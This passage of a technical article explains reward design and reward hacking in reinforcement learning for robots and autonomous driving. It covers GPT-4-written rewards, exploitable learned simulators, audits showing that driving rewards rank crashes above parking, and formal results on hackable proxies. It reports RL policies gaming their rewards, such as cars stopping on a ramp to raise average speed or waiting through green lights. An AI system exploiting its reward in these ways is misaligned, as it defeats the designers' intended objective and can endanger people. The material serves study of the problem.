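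The method has three stages. In the first, GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward formulas as computer programs. The software trains a policy with each formula, scores the policies on the task, and sends the scores and training statistics back to GPT-4, which writes improved formulas. On a later task, one revision raised the average score during training from 115 to 407. This stage builds on Eureka, an earlier method designed only for simulation.

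In the second stage, the software takes the policy trained with the best formula and changes one physical quantity at a time, recording the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. In the third stage, GPT-4 receives these limits, chooses which quantities to randomise and sets narrower ranges. For example, the Go1 policy succeeded at friction values from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 suggested 0.5 to 5 as one range. GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers trained policies with all of them.

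Without the safety instruction, the first-stage prompt is only a request for a formula that makes the robot run forward at exactly 2 metres a second. The instruction adds that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with a torso height of about 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits.

The instruction changed the form of the reward as well as its contents. Without it, GPT-4's final formula was a sum:

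exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in commands) − 0.25 × (speed of rotation)

With it, the final formula was a product of five factors:

exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 × height error) × exp(−5 × tilt) × (1 if all joints are within their limits, otherwise 0) × exp(−0.1 × change in commands)

Here v is the forward speed. Both formulas penalise jerky commands, but the first leaves out posture. Suppose the robot runs at exactly 2 metres a second with its body permanently tilted by 30°. The first formula gives it the full point for speed, because a constant tilt involves no rotation. In the second, the tilt factor limits the reward to about 0.075. An upright robot standing still would earn 0.135, so running with that tilt earns less than standing upright and still. Speed can't make up for bad posture in the second formula as it can in the first, because the factors are multiplied rather than added. One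 very low factor keeps the whole reward low, and a single joint past its limit reduces it to zero.

According to Ma and colleagues, such a search needs the instruction because a policy in simulation can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore tends to select formulas without safety terms. The instruction doesn't change this, because the score for the running task still measures only how closely the robot keeps to the target speed. The safety terms therefore depend on what GPT-4 proposes. Neither formula penalises torque or collisions, although the human-written reward for the same robot covers both.

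The real robot ran on a five-metre track. The table gives averages.

| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | human-designed ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4, with safety instruction | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
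| Human-written | human-designed ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The policy in the first row came from a search for high scores in simulation, but it failed to walk on the real Go1. The second row is the fairest comparison, because neither policy was trained with randomised physics. The difference is large, but each row tests only one final reward formula. GPT-4 writes a different reward each time, so another search without the safety instruction might have produced one that transferred. The differences between the lower rows are less certain, because results within most of them varied by several tenths of a metre per second.

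Even with a safe reward, a policy can behave dangerously on a real robot because of the simulated physics it trained on. When Ma and colleagues kept the same reward but had GPT-4 choose the randomisation ranges without the limits from the second stage, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot. Many immediately triggered the cut-out that protects the robot's motors.

In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube, and the simulator's errors affected the reward directly. The simulation sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed. The researchers therefore set a target of about 0.25 radians a second and capped the task score at that speed, so that false readings above it could not raise the score further. On the real hand, the best of the 16 policies turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed setup. On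 average, the 16 policies turned the cube 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed one never dropped it. The average is the better guide to what an engineer would get, because Ma and colleagues could identify the best policy only by testing them all on hardware.

For a third task, they trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator could represent the ball only as a solid sphere. They told GPT-4 about this, and it varied the ball's bounciness and mass widely to compensate. The policy still transferred well, and the robot stayed on a real ball for 15.4 seconds on average. It lasted 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the software kept changing the physics and disturbing the robot. A loose strap also supported the real robot in the laboratory.

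### When the simulator is itself learned

Engineers write the equations in MuJoCo by hand. A *world model* is a learned alternative, usually a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. It can model things that are hard to write equations for, such as cloth or camera images. It also makes errors, especially in situations that were rare in its training data, and a policy trained inside it can learn to depend on those errors.

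*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal account of this problem. Its definition concerns how two models of the physics rank policies, and it mirrors an earlier definition of hackable rewards. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π under the real physics and J′(π) for its expected return under the model. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

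J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

π′ scores higher than π in the model, even though π is better in reality. If the measured ranking is right, the Open Ant's simulator is exploitable in this sense, because the policy that came first in simulation ranked below five others on the real floor. A model can predict quite accurately and still be exploitable under this definition, since a small error can swap the order of two policies that perform about equally well.

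The main result is that such reversals are almost unavoidable. It applies to any set that contains a policy and all the policies produced by sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Such a set contains a reversed pair unless the real physics and the model rank all its policies identically, or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. Limiting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent reversals, because the result covers those policies too.

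The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. Usually, some adjustment raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, so the two rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. Avoiding this requires the direction of steepest improvement to be the same in the model and in reality wherever both returns can still change. The paper proves that the two then rank all the policies in the same order.

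The paper also connects two faults that engineers try to tell apart, a wrong physics model and a flawed reward. Whenever a wrong model puts two policies in the wrong order, some flawed reward would do the same under the correct physics. The reverse isn't always true. For example, if a robot always presses one of two buttons and the reward depends only on which one it presses, a wrong reward can reverse the ranking but an error in the physics can't.

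A reversed pair matters little when the difference is small, as when two gaits differ in speed by a millimetre a minute. The paper so defines a weaker condition, in which a reversal counts only if both differences in return are larger than some tolerance ε. It then examines how far ahead a policy can plan without risking a reversal of that size.

The answer depends on δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any outcome of a single step. If δ is 0.01, the model's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the *safe horizon* is

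H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

As long as 1/(1 − γ) is no larger than H, no reversal can exceed ε. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, or about a fifth of a second for a robot that acts 50 times a second. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule that the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps here.

The soccer robot trained with γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps. Guaranteeing the same tolerance over that horizon would require a δ of about 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. Because of the square root in the formula, a horizon about ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The formula describes the worst case, so a less accurate model may still rank the policies well enough.

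The proofs cover only systems with a finite number of states and actions, while a robot's joint angles and torques vary continuously. The error measure, δ, also suits robots poorly because it can ignore the size of an error. If a model predicts that a foot will land exactly one millimetre from where it really lands, the predicted and real distributions don't overlap, so δ takes its maximum value of 1, just as it would for an error of a metre. The safe horizon is then only 1 + ε steps, however well the robot walks.

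## Driving rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

The soccer researchers learned that their reward needed a knee penalty because gears kept breaking on a miniature robot. Engineers can't set a car's crash penalty by trial and error on public roads, so they have to check it before the car drives. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight such checks and applied them to the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, and for nine of those they had to ask the authors for missing details.

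The return of a drive that ends in a crash could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions. Under seven of those nine, a car that crashes halfway to its destination earns more than a car that never leaves its parking space.

These are research rewards. The audit does not show that any company has used one of them in a car on public roads.

### Eight checks for a reward

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look.

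| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | terms that score a way of driving instead of its results | a penalty for changing lanes |
| Order of preference | a worse drive earns more than a better one | a crash earns more than parking |
| Indifference point | the reward tolerates more risk than people do | driving pays even with a crash every kilometre |
| Learnable loophole | a trained policy keeps doing something undesirable that pays | a racing car stays in the middle of the track |
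| Missing attribute | a result that people care about has no term | passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | two terms count the same result | a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer tuned the reward until the policy looked good | all eight teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | the paper omits the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending a run | nine of the ten papers |

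Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, and two more arguably did. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely included shaping terms, but none of the eight separated these terms from the reward for the task itself or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. Shaping can be dangerous. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

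### Crashing halfway or staying parked

People can compare two drives more easily than they can score one, as with the video clips of simulated robots. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip certain to end in a collision. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the return of a parked car, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that completes the trip. They ignored discounting and generally assumed a one-kilometre route where a paper gave no usable length.

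The table gives five of the results.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving with CIRL (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Turning at a junction (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd with LeTS-Drive (2019) | −120 | about −2,340 | −31.4 |

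(The appendix prints a different crash return for LeTS-Drive. The figure here follows from the reward formula and agrees with the indifference point that Knox and colleagues report.)

In the first three rows, the crash penalty is tiny compared with the reward for moving. The 2017 CARLA reward gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which the car regains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It deducts another two points for swerving fully into the other lane. The roundabout task deducts ten points for a collision, about as much as the car earns in a fifth of a second.

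A completed trip still earns roughly twice as much reward as a crash halfway, so none of these rewards encourages a competent policy to crash on purpose. Ranking a crash above staying parked matters when the car can't drive safely and its only options are to drive badly or stay parked. People face the same choice in severe weather and sometimes stay home. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

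*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric for how well a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. Any mistakes in the person's answers carry over into the metric, just as people's mistakes carried over into the learned reward when the gripper only seemed to grasp.

### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can rank a successful trip, parking and a crash in the right order and still allow far too many crashes. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 10 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, success earns 10, parking earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 5 − 10 = −5, which is the correct order.

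To find out how much risk this reward tolerates, let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. Driving and parking have the same average return when

10p − 5(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. The car then completes one trip for every two crashes. It covers 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres and crashes twice, or once every 10 kilometres. This is the *indifference point*. A car that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

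The car earns one point per kilometre and loses the penalty at each crash, so it reaches the indifference point when the penalty equals the number of kilometres it drives per crash. An engineer who will tolerate only one crash per 500,000 kilometres therefore needs a penalty of 500,000, which is 50,000 times the 10-point reward for a successful trip. With a penalty of 1,000, or 100 times that reward, driving still scores higher than staying parked for a car that crashes every 1,001 kilometres.

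A penalty for parking makes it easier for unsafe driving to score better than staying parked. If the car in this example loses 5 points for failing to set off, it scores the same by staying parked as by crashing halfway through every trip. Many driving rewards include a similar penalty, because they subtract a little at every step to discourage slow driving, and a parked car keeps losing points until time runs out.

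Knox and colleagues applied the calculation to the two rewards that had passed the previous check. In the junction task, the indifference point is one crash per 0.11 kilometres, or about five successful turns for every crash. For LeTS-Drive, it is one crash per 1.02 kilometres, the lowest crash rate of the nine. Even so, under this reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the United States would earn more by driving than by staying parked.

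That estimate multiplies the crash rate of all drivers of that age by 37 to allow for alcohol. The factor of 2,000 implies roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres for the drunk teenagers and one per 75,000 kilometres for the whole age group. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover crashes reported to the police, while the LeTS-Drive car averages about five kilometres an hour and is penalised for any collision with a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle. But the reward would look cautious only if these differences accounted for a factor of 2,000.

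The calculation doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the weights don't depend on a designer's guess. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, the penalty for a crash that kills one person should equal the reward for driving 11.6 million kilometres. Some terms are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

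### Why designers keep the penalty small

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. Early in training, a policy crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it to stand still. Suppose it crashes every 100 metres, earning 0.1 points before each crash and losing 500,000 for it. Parking then scores far higher than anything else it has tried. Once it stops moving, it no longer gathers the experience it needs to improve.

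Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but do not think it justifies a lenient reward, since parking is the right choice for a car that crashes every 100 metres. They suggest that training could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that driving earns a positive net reward from the beginning. Alternatively, the designer can raise the penalty in stages. With a penalty of 0.05, a car that crashes every 100 metres still earns a small net reward by driving. When it manages 10 kilometres between crashes, the designer can raise the penalty to 5, and so on up to 500,000. The penalty must always stay below the number of kilometres the car covers per crash.

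The temporary penalties are a form of shaping, and they stop affecting which policy is best once the penalty reaches its full value. The schedule may never reach that value, though. If the car stops improving at 20,000 kilometres per crash, a penalty of 500,000 makes it park, which is what an owner with that standard would want. Knox and colleagues propose this strategy without testing it and list a demonstration as future work.

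### Tuning until the driving looks right

Most designers of driving rewards tune their weights by trial and error, as designers of walking rewards do. Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error.

This may explain why the audit found no obvious loopholes like the circling bicycle. A designer who sees a car going in circles changes the reward, but a crash penalty that is thousands of times too small is much harder to notice because the trained car may drive well enough on the routes the designer watches.

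The final weights may also work only in the conditions used to tune them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed in a scene that looked easy, a rather empty road with two other vehicles. A designer who tests a reward only on scenes that look difficult could miss such a failure.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To study the effects, they used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

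The researchers compared 5,196 such rewards while changing the learning algorithm or its settings, such as the discount factor. Some rewards produced good policies under one setting and poor ones under another. Rankings of the rewards by the true score of the resulting policies were largely uncorrelated across settings. A designer who tunes a reward with one algorithm and then uses it to compare several therefore gives the algorithm used for tuning an advantage.

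In a second study, 30 experts each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of these experts, 68% wrote overfitted rewards, which worked better with their own algorithm and settings than with others. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

Booth and colleagues attribute many of these errors to experts setting rewards by how good each situation is, while the algorithm adds the rewards up over time. For example, an expert might give −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being fed. The order is sensible, but if the food is six moves from the water, the agent earns more by staying beside the water and never eating. An agent that visits the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 5 points more than being hungry but not thirsty. It then loses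 1.5 points a step walking back thirsty, or 9 in total. An agent that stays beside the water loses only 1.5 points each time it gets thirsty, because it can drink at once.

The grid world is far simpler than driving, so its percentages don't carry over to driving rewards. But driving rewards are probably harder to design, because the grid-world experts had only four numbers to choose, and a driving reward also includes speeds, distances and rare events.

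Language models can now do some of this tuning, as GPT-4 did for the Go1 robot, but the resulting rewards can still be wrong. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted failures in machine-written rewards for 20 tasks with robot hands. The policy earned a high reward while failing the task with 10.4% of the rewards from Eureka and 4.7% of those from another method, URDP. The paper presents a competing method, so an independent count would be useful.

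### CaRL and the reward for covering the route

Some newer driving systems use much simpler rewards. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward a simulated car almost entirely for covering its route. At each step it receives

r = (percentage of the route covered in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and lower when it breaks the rule. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run and sets T to 1. Otherwise T is 0.

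A completed route without violations earns 100. A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car earns 0, so this reward also ranks the crash above parking. On a one-kilometre training route, each percentage point of the route is 10 metres, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking if the car averages more than 10 metres before it crashes.

Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that, early in training, the car would not lose reward for starting to drive. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the run, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. Without discounting, this loss shrinks as the car nears the end. The car loses 51 points if it crashes halfway, but at most two if it crashes in the last 10 metres.

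Discounting makes the loss from a crash much smaller and less dependent on where the crash happens. CaRL trains with γ = 0.99 at ten steps a second. Its final policy averages 16.4 kilometres an hour, which earns about 0.046 points a step on a one-kilometre route. At that speed, the discounted future reward is about 4.6 points unless the route is nearly over. Including T, the loss from a crash is about 5.6 points, equal to the reward for 56 metres of driving.

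Despite this, the trained policy was safer than its closest competitors. On a benchmark of 36 simulated routes, CaRL collided with vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier learned policy with a more complicated reward. PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written driving rules, had half CaRL's collision rate, although it also received information about the hazards ahead. The comparison with parking therefore reveals a fault in how the reward ranks outcomes, but it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash.

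The benchmark's own score has the same fault. It multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty factor for its violations, so a car that crashes halfway scores more than a parked car, which scores zero. Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that the best policy under it is also the best under this score, which is sensible if the score measures good driving.

Rewarding route completion also gives two very different services the same score. Knox and colleagues imagine one car that always stops halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50 points under CaRL's reward, but most passengers would prefer the second car to one that always leaves them stranded.

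### Waiting at a green light

CaRL's simple reward was designed to avoid loopholes in more detailed ones. Roach's reward, for example, compares the car's speed with a target speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car waiting there earns the full speed reward. Traffic lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green phase too.

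Suppose a traffic light is red for 27 seconds and green for three. If a waiting car earns one point a second during red and nothing during green, it collects 27 of the 30 available points with no risk of a collision. Driving on could earn up to 30, but a car still learning to drive would often crash first.

Many training runs eventually stopped producing this behaviour, but the final policies still slowed down near green lights. In one example, the car slowed from four metres a second to three as it approached the light, then accelerated to five after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that slowing down increases the chance of meeting the next red light. CaRL's reward removes this incentive because a route is worth only 100 points and waiting earns none.

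The Roach reward also depended heavily on a training setting, much as the grid-world rewards did. Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of steps the algorithm uses for each policy update from 256 to 1,024. The average driving score with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 out of 100, while the score with CaRL's rose from 21 to 38. With the larger setting, the Roach policy got stuck not driving on many routes because it still earned good rewards there for its position and direction, so a car can learn to stay parked even when its reward contains plenty of guidance on how to drive.

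Simulators offer some protection against this. In nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, the car starts each run at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so it has to deal with traffic from the first step. Recorded cars also don't react to a stationary car and may drive into it. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier system whose reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts, staying parked forever would be the best policy under that reward. The system learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because recorded cars would hit it if it stood still.

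Jaeger and colleagues' reconstruction of Think2Drive (2024), a driving system whose code is not public, also has a small crash penalty. It gives one point for each metre travelled, plus a reward for matching a target speed. A collision deducts one point plus the car's speed in metres per second. A crash at 10 metres per second therefore loses 11 points, the same number the car earns by travelling 11 metres. Driving half of a one-kilometre route earns 500 points for distance alone.

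### Gigaflow and rewards with adjustable weights

Gigaflow (2025) keeps the long list of terms but doesn't use a single set of weights. It trains by *self-play*, in which one policy controls all the cars in the simulated traffic and so trains against copies of itself. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), training lasted ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same kind of reward. Its terms cover safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, with penalties for running red lights, speeding, reversing and driving against the direction of the lane. The car earns reward for moving along its lane, a bonus for reaching its goal, and a small penalty at every step. At the start of each run, the software draws random reward weights for each car and gives them to the policy as an extra input. With this method, called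 *reward conditioning*, a single policy learns to drive cautiously under some weights and aggressively under others, and the engineer picks the weights after training.

With reward conditioning, the indifference test has to cover each set of weights. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and the software draws crash penalties between 1 and 1,000. The indifference point ranges from one crash per kilometre to one per 1,000 kilometres. An engineer who wants a car that crashes no more than once per 500,000 kilometres could enter a penalty of 500,000, but the policy has never trained with a penalty that large and may not respond sensibly. As *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out, reward conditioning moves the design effort from shaping the reward to searching over the distribution of its weights.

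Gigaflow's mileage does help it learn from rare crashes. A car that crashed once per 500,000 kilometres would crash about 3,200 times in Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres of training. CaRL's 300 million training steps in CARLA cover only about 137,000 kilometres at its final average speed. A car with the same crash rate would probably complete that training without crashing, in which case a heavier crash penalty would never be applied.

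Driving policies trained against copies of themselves can perform differently among other kinds of cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies with either a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, or a complex one that also covered comfort and keeping to the lane. It tested each policy against copies of itself and against cars that follow a standard formula for keeping their distance. At-fault collision rates differed between the two kinds of traffic, and the gap was larger with the complex reward. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it adds a reward for driving the way a model of human drivers would.

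Moving to a simulator with different rules or roads can expose faults in the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies with a method similar to Gigaflow's, on a detailed map of the real city where they eventually want to deploy them. The policies scored below Gigaflow on two standard simulated benchmarks, and the researchers traced the difference to specific failures, including reward hacking at traffic lights and the lack of any incentive to stop at stop signs. The designers left the stop-sign rule out of the reward, just as Bora's reward left out the waist, so a car that drives through a stop sign is not exploiting a loophole.

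## Why a more capable controller can do worse

A flaw in a reward may do no harm until a policy is good enough to exploit it. In the worked example, the missing damage penalty would never have affected the delivery robot's behaviour if its motors had been too weak to go faster than v = 2. Pan and colleagues looked for the same effect by writing nine flawed rewards for four simulators, training neural networks of different sizes on each reward, and recording both the true reward and the proxy.

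### The cars that stopped on the ramp

The main case is a simulated motorway with an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard formula for human driving, which makes them go as fast as they can and brake when too close to the car in front. The policy controls a few self-driving cars that have to join from the ramp. It receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and outputs an acceleration.

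The true objective is short journeys with little acceleration. The proxy replaces journey time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp, leaving their passengers stranded. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic, which greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, no longer had to make room for them.

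Suppose there are 18 cars on the motorway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 drive at 20 metres a second. If the two stop, the other 18 can drive at 25 metres a second, and the average speed rises to 18 × 25 / 20 = 22.5. Over one kilometre, every journey takes 50 seconds if the two merge. If they stop, 18 journeys take 40 seconds, and if the other two take ten minutes, the average is 96 seconds. A stopped car counts as only one zero among the 20 speeds, however long it waits, but every second of waiting adds to the average journey time.

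Beyond a certain network size, the controller switched from merging to blocking, and the proxy reward rose quickly while the true reward fell quickly. Pan and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition. A simple model shows how a gradual gain in ability could cause it. Suppose any network can learn a merging policy that averages 20 metres a second, while the best blocking policy a network can learn starts at 15 and improves with the network's size. Training produces merging until blocking reaches 20, and then it produces blocking. At the switch, the average speed barely changes, but the average journey jumps from 50 seconds to about 100, and tests on only the smaller networks would not have revealed this in advance.

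### Nine flawed rewards

In the insulin task, a policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The proxy measures the risk to the patient's health. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient who has trouble paying for it. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and treatment became more expensive overall.

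Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A policy that gives 20 extra units a day adds about $2,340 a year in insulin costs, so it saves money only if it prevents more than about 1.7 emergency visits a year. Many people would happily pay this for better health. Whether the policy has failed depends on whose objective counts as the true one, so this example is less clearly a failure than the blocked ramp.

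The table shows what happened with each reward as the networks grew.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too small | no | no |
| Traffic | penalty for changing lanes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of journey time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
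| Epidemic | too little weight on health | no | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Riverraid (video game) | points for surviving without shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

So the true reward fell in five cases out of nine, and abruptly in four. In one Riverraid task, greater ability helped. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints. (Some networks also found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so that it survived without flying anywhere.)

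Network size was the main measure of capability, and the number of parameters varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues tried three other measures, each in one simulator:

- In traffic, they rounded the accelerations less coarsely. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
- In the epidemic, they gave the policy better information by testing more people for infection. The true reward fell slightly.
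- In Riverraid, they trained for longer on the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell.

The Riverraid result seems to contradict the table, which lists that proxy as harmless. This is probably because the table records only the effect of network size.

These experiments show that a better controller can do worse under the same reward, but they can't show how often this happens. Pan and colleagues built the proxies to study reward hacking, and three of the four abrupt falls come from one traffic simulator. None of the tasks involves a robot with arms or legs. Still, an engineer who approved a reward after watching a weak policy has reason to check it again after switching to a larger network, a better sensor or finer motor control.

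Pan and colleagues also tested three automatic detectors, which compare a new policy's actions with those of a small trusted policy. On the task with the blocked ramp, the trusted policy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units. Given a problematic policy and an acceptable one, the detectors gave the problematic policy the higher alarm score 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result on the epidemic task was 88%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

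### Why almost every proxy is hackable in theory

Is there any proxy that stays safe however capable the policy becomes? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition of safety and prove that very few proxies meet it. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

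J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. The definition of an exploitable simulator has the same form, except that the physics is wrong instead of the reward.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan with a higher proxy reward then cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, which offsets the point lost if the robot skips the kitchen.

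The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 versus 0.5), but its true value is lower (0.6 versus 1.5).

The theorem generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is safe only if both rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. A reward that ranks every policy correctly is as good as the true one, and potential-based shaping preserves this ranking. If a reward gives every policy the same return, it can't be used to choose between them. The proof relies on the fact that a return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that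 action there. As with exploitable simulators, some small change to the policy then raises one return and lowers the other, unless both increase in the same direction.

Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help either. But with a finite list of policies, there is always some safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

But the theorem does not predict how often hacking occurs, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference in true reward is tiny and training would never move between those two policies. The definition also counts harmless reversals. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give that policy a low score. The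 theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, but if it carried over to the simulators used by Pan and colleagues, practically all nine of their proxies would be hackable, yet larger networks lowered the true reward in only five cases.

### When a correlation breaks down

A more practical definition would separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones and count only real harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, an existing way of doing the task, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

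Average speed meets the first condition. When cars drive as people do, high average speeds go with short journeys. But people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't show what happens when cars do, and the larger networks learned to make them stop there. Pan and colleagues had instead measured the correlation over runs of their learned policies, and found it was negative for this proxy. It was clearly positive in most of their other tasks, including some where hacking occurred, so a positive correlation doesn't rule out hacking.

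The remedy is to let the policy pursue the proxy but charge it for going where the base policy rarely goes. Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. The distance between the new policy and the base policy is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum of μ_new(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a), minus 1

χ² is zero if the two policies spend the same share of time in every situation, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never did. Suppose cars on the ramp are stationary 1% of the time under the base policy. If a new policy raises this to 2% and changes nothing else about the mix of situations, χ² is about 0.01. If it raises the share to 10%, χ² is about 0.82.

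Let P be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and T its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is r, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ [P − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r

With r = 0.8 and cars stationary 10% of the time, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 0.905 ≈ 0.54. A proxy gain of 0.7 guarantees a true gain of about 0.2, but a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees no improvement. With cars stationary 2% of the time, any proxy gain above 0.06 is enough. Training therefore maximises

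proxy return − λ√χ²

where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy. The weaker the correlation, the closer the policy has to stay to the base.

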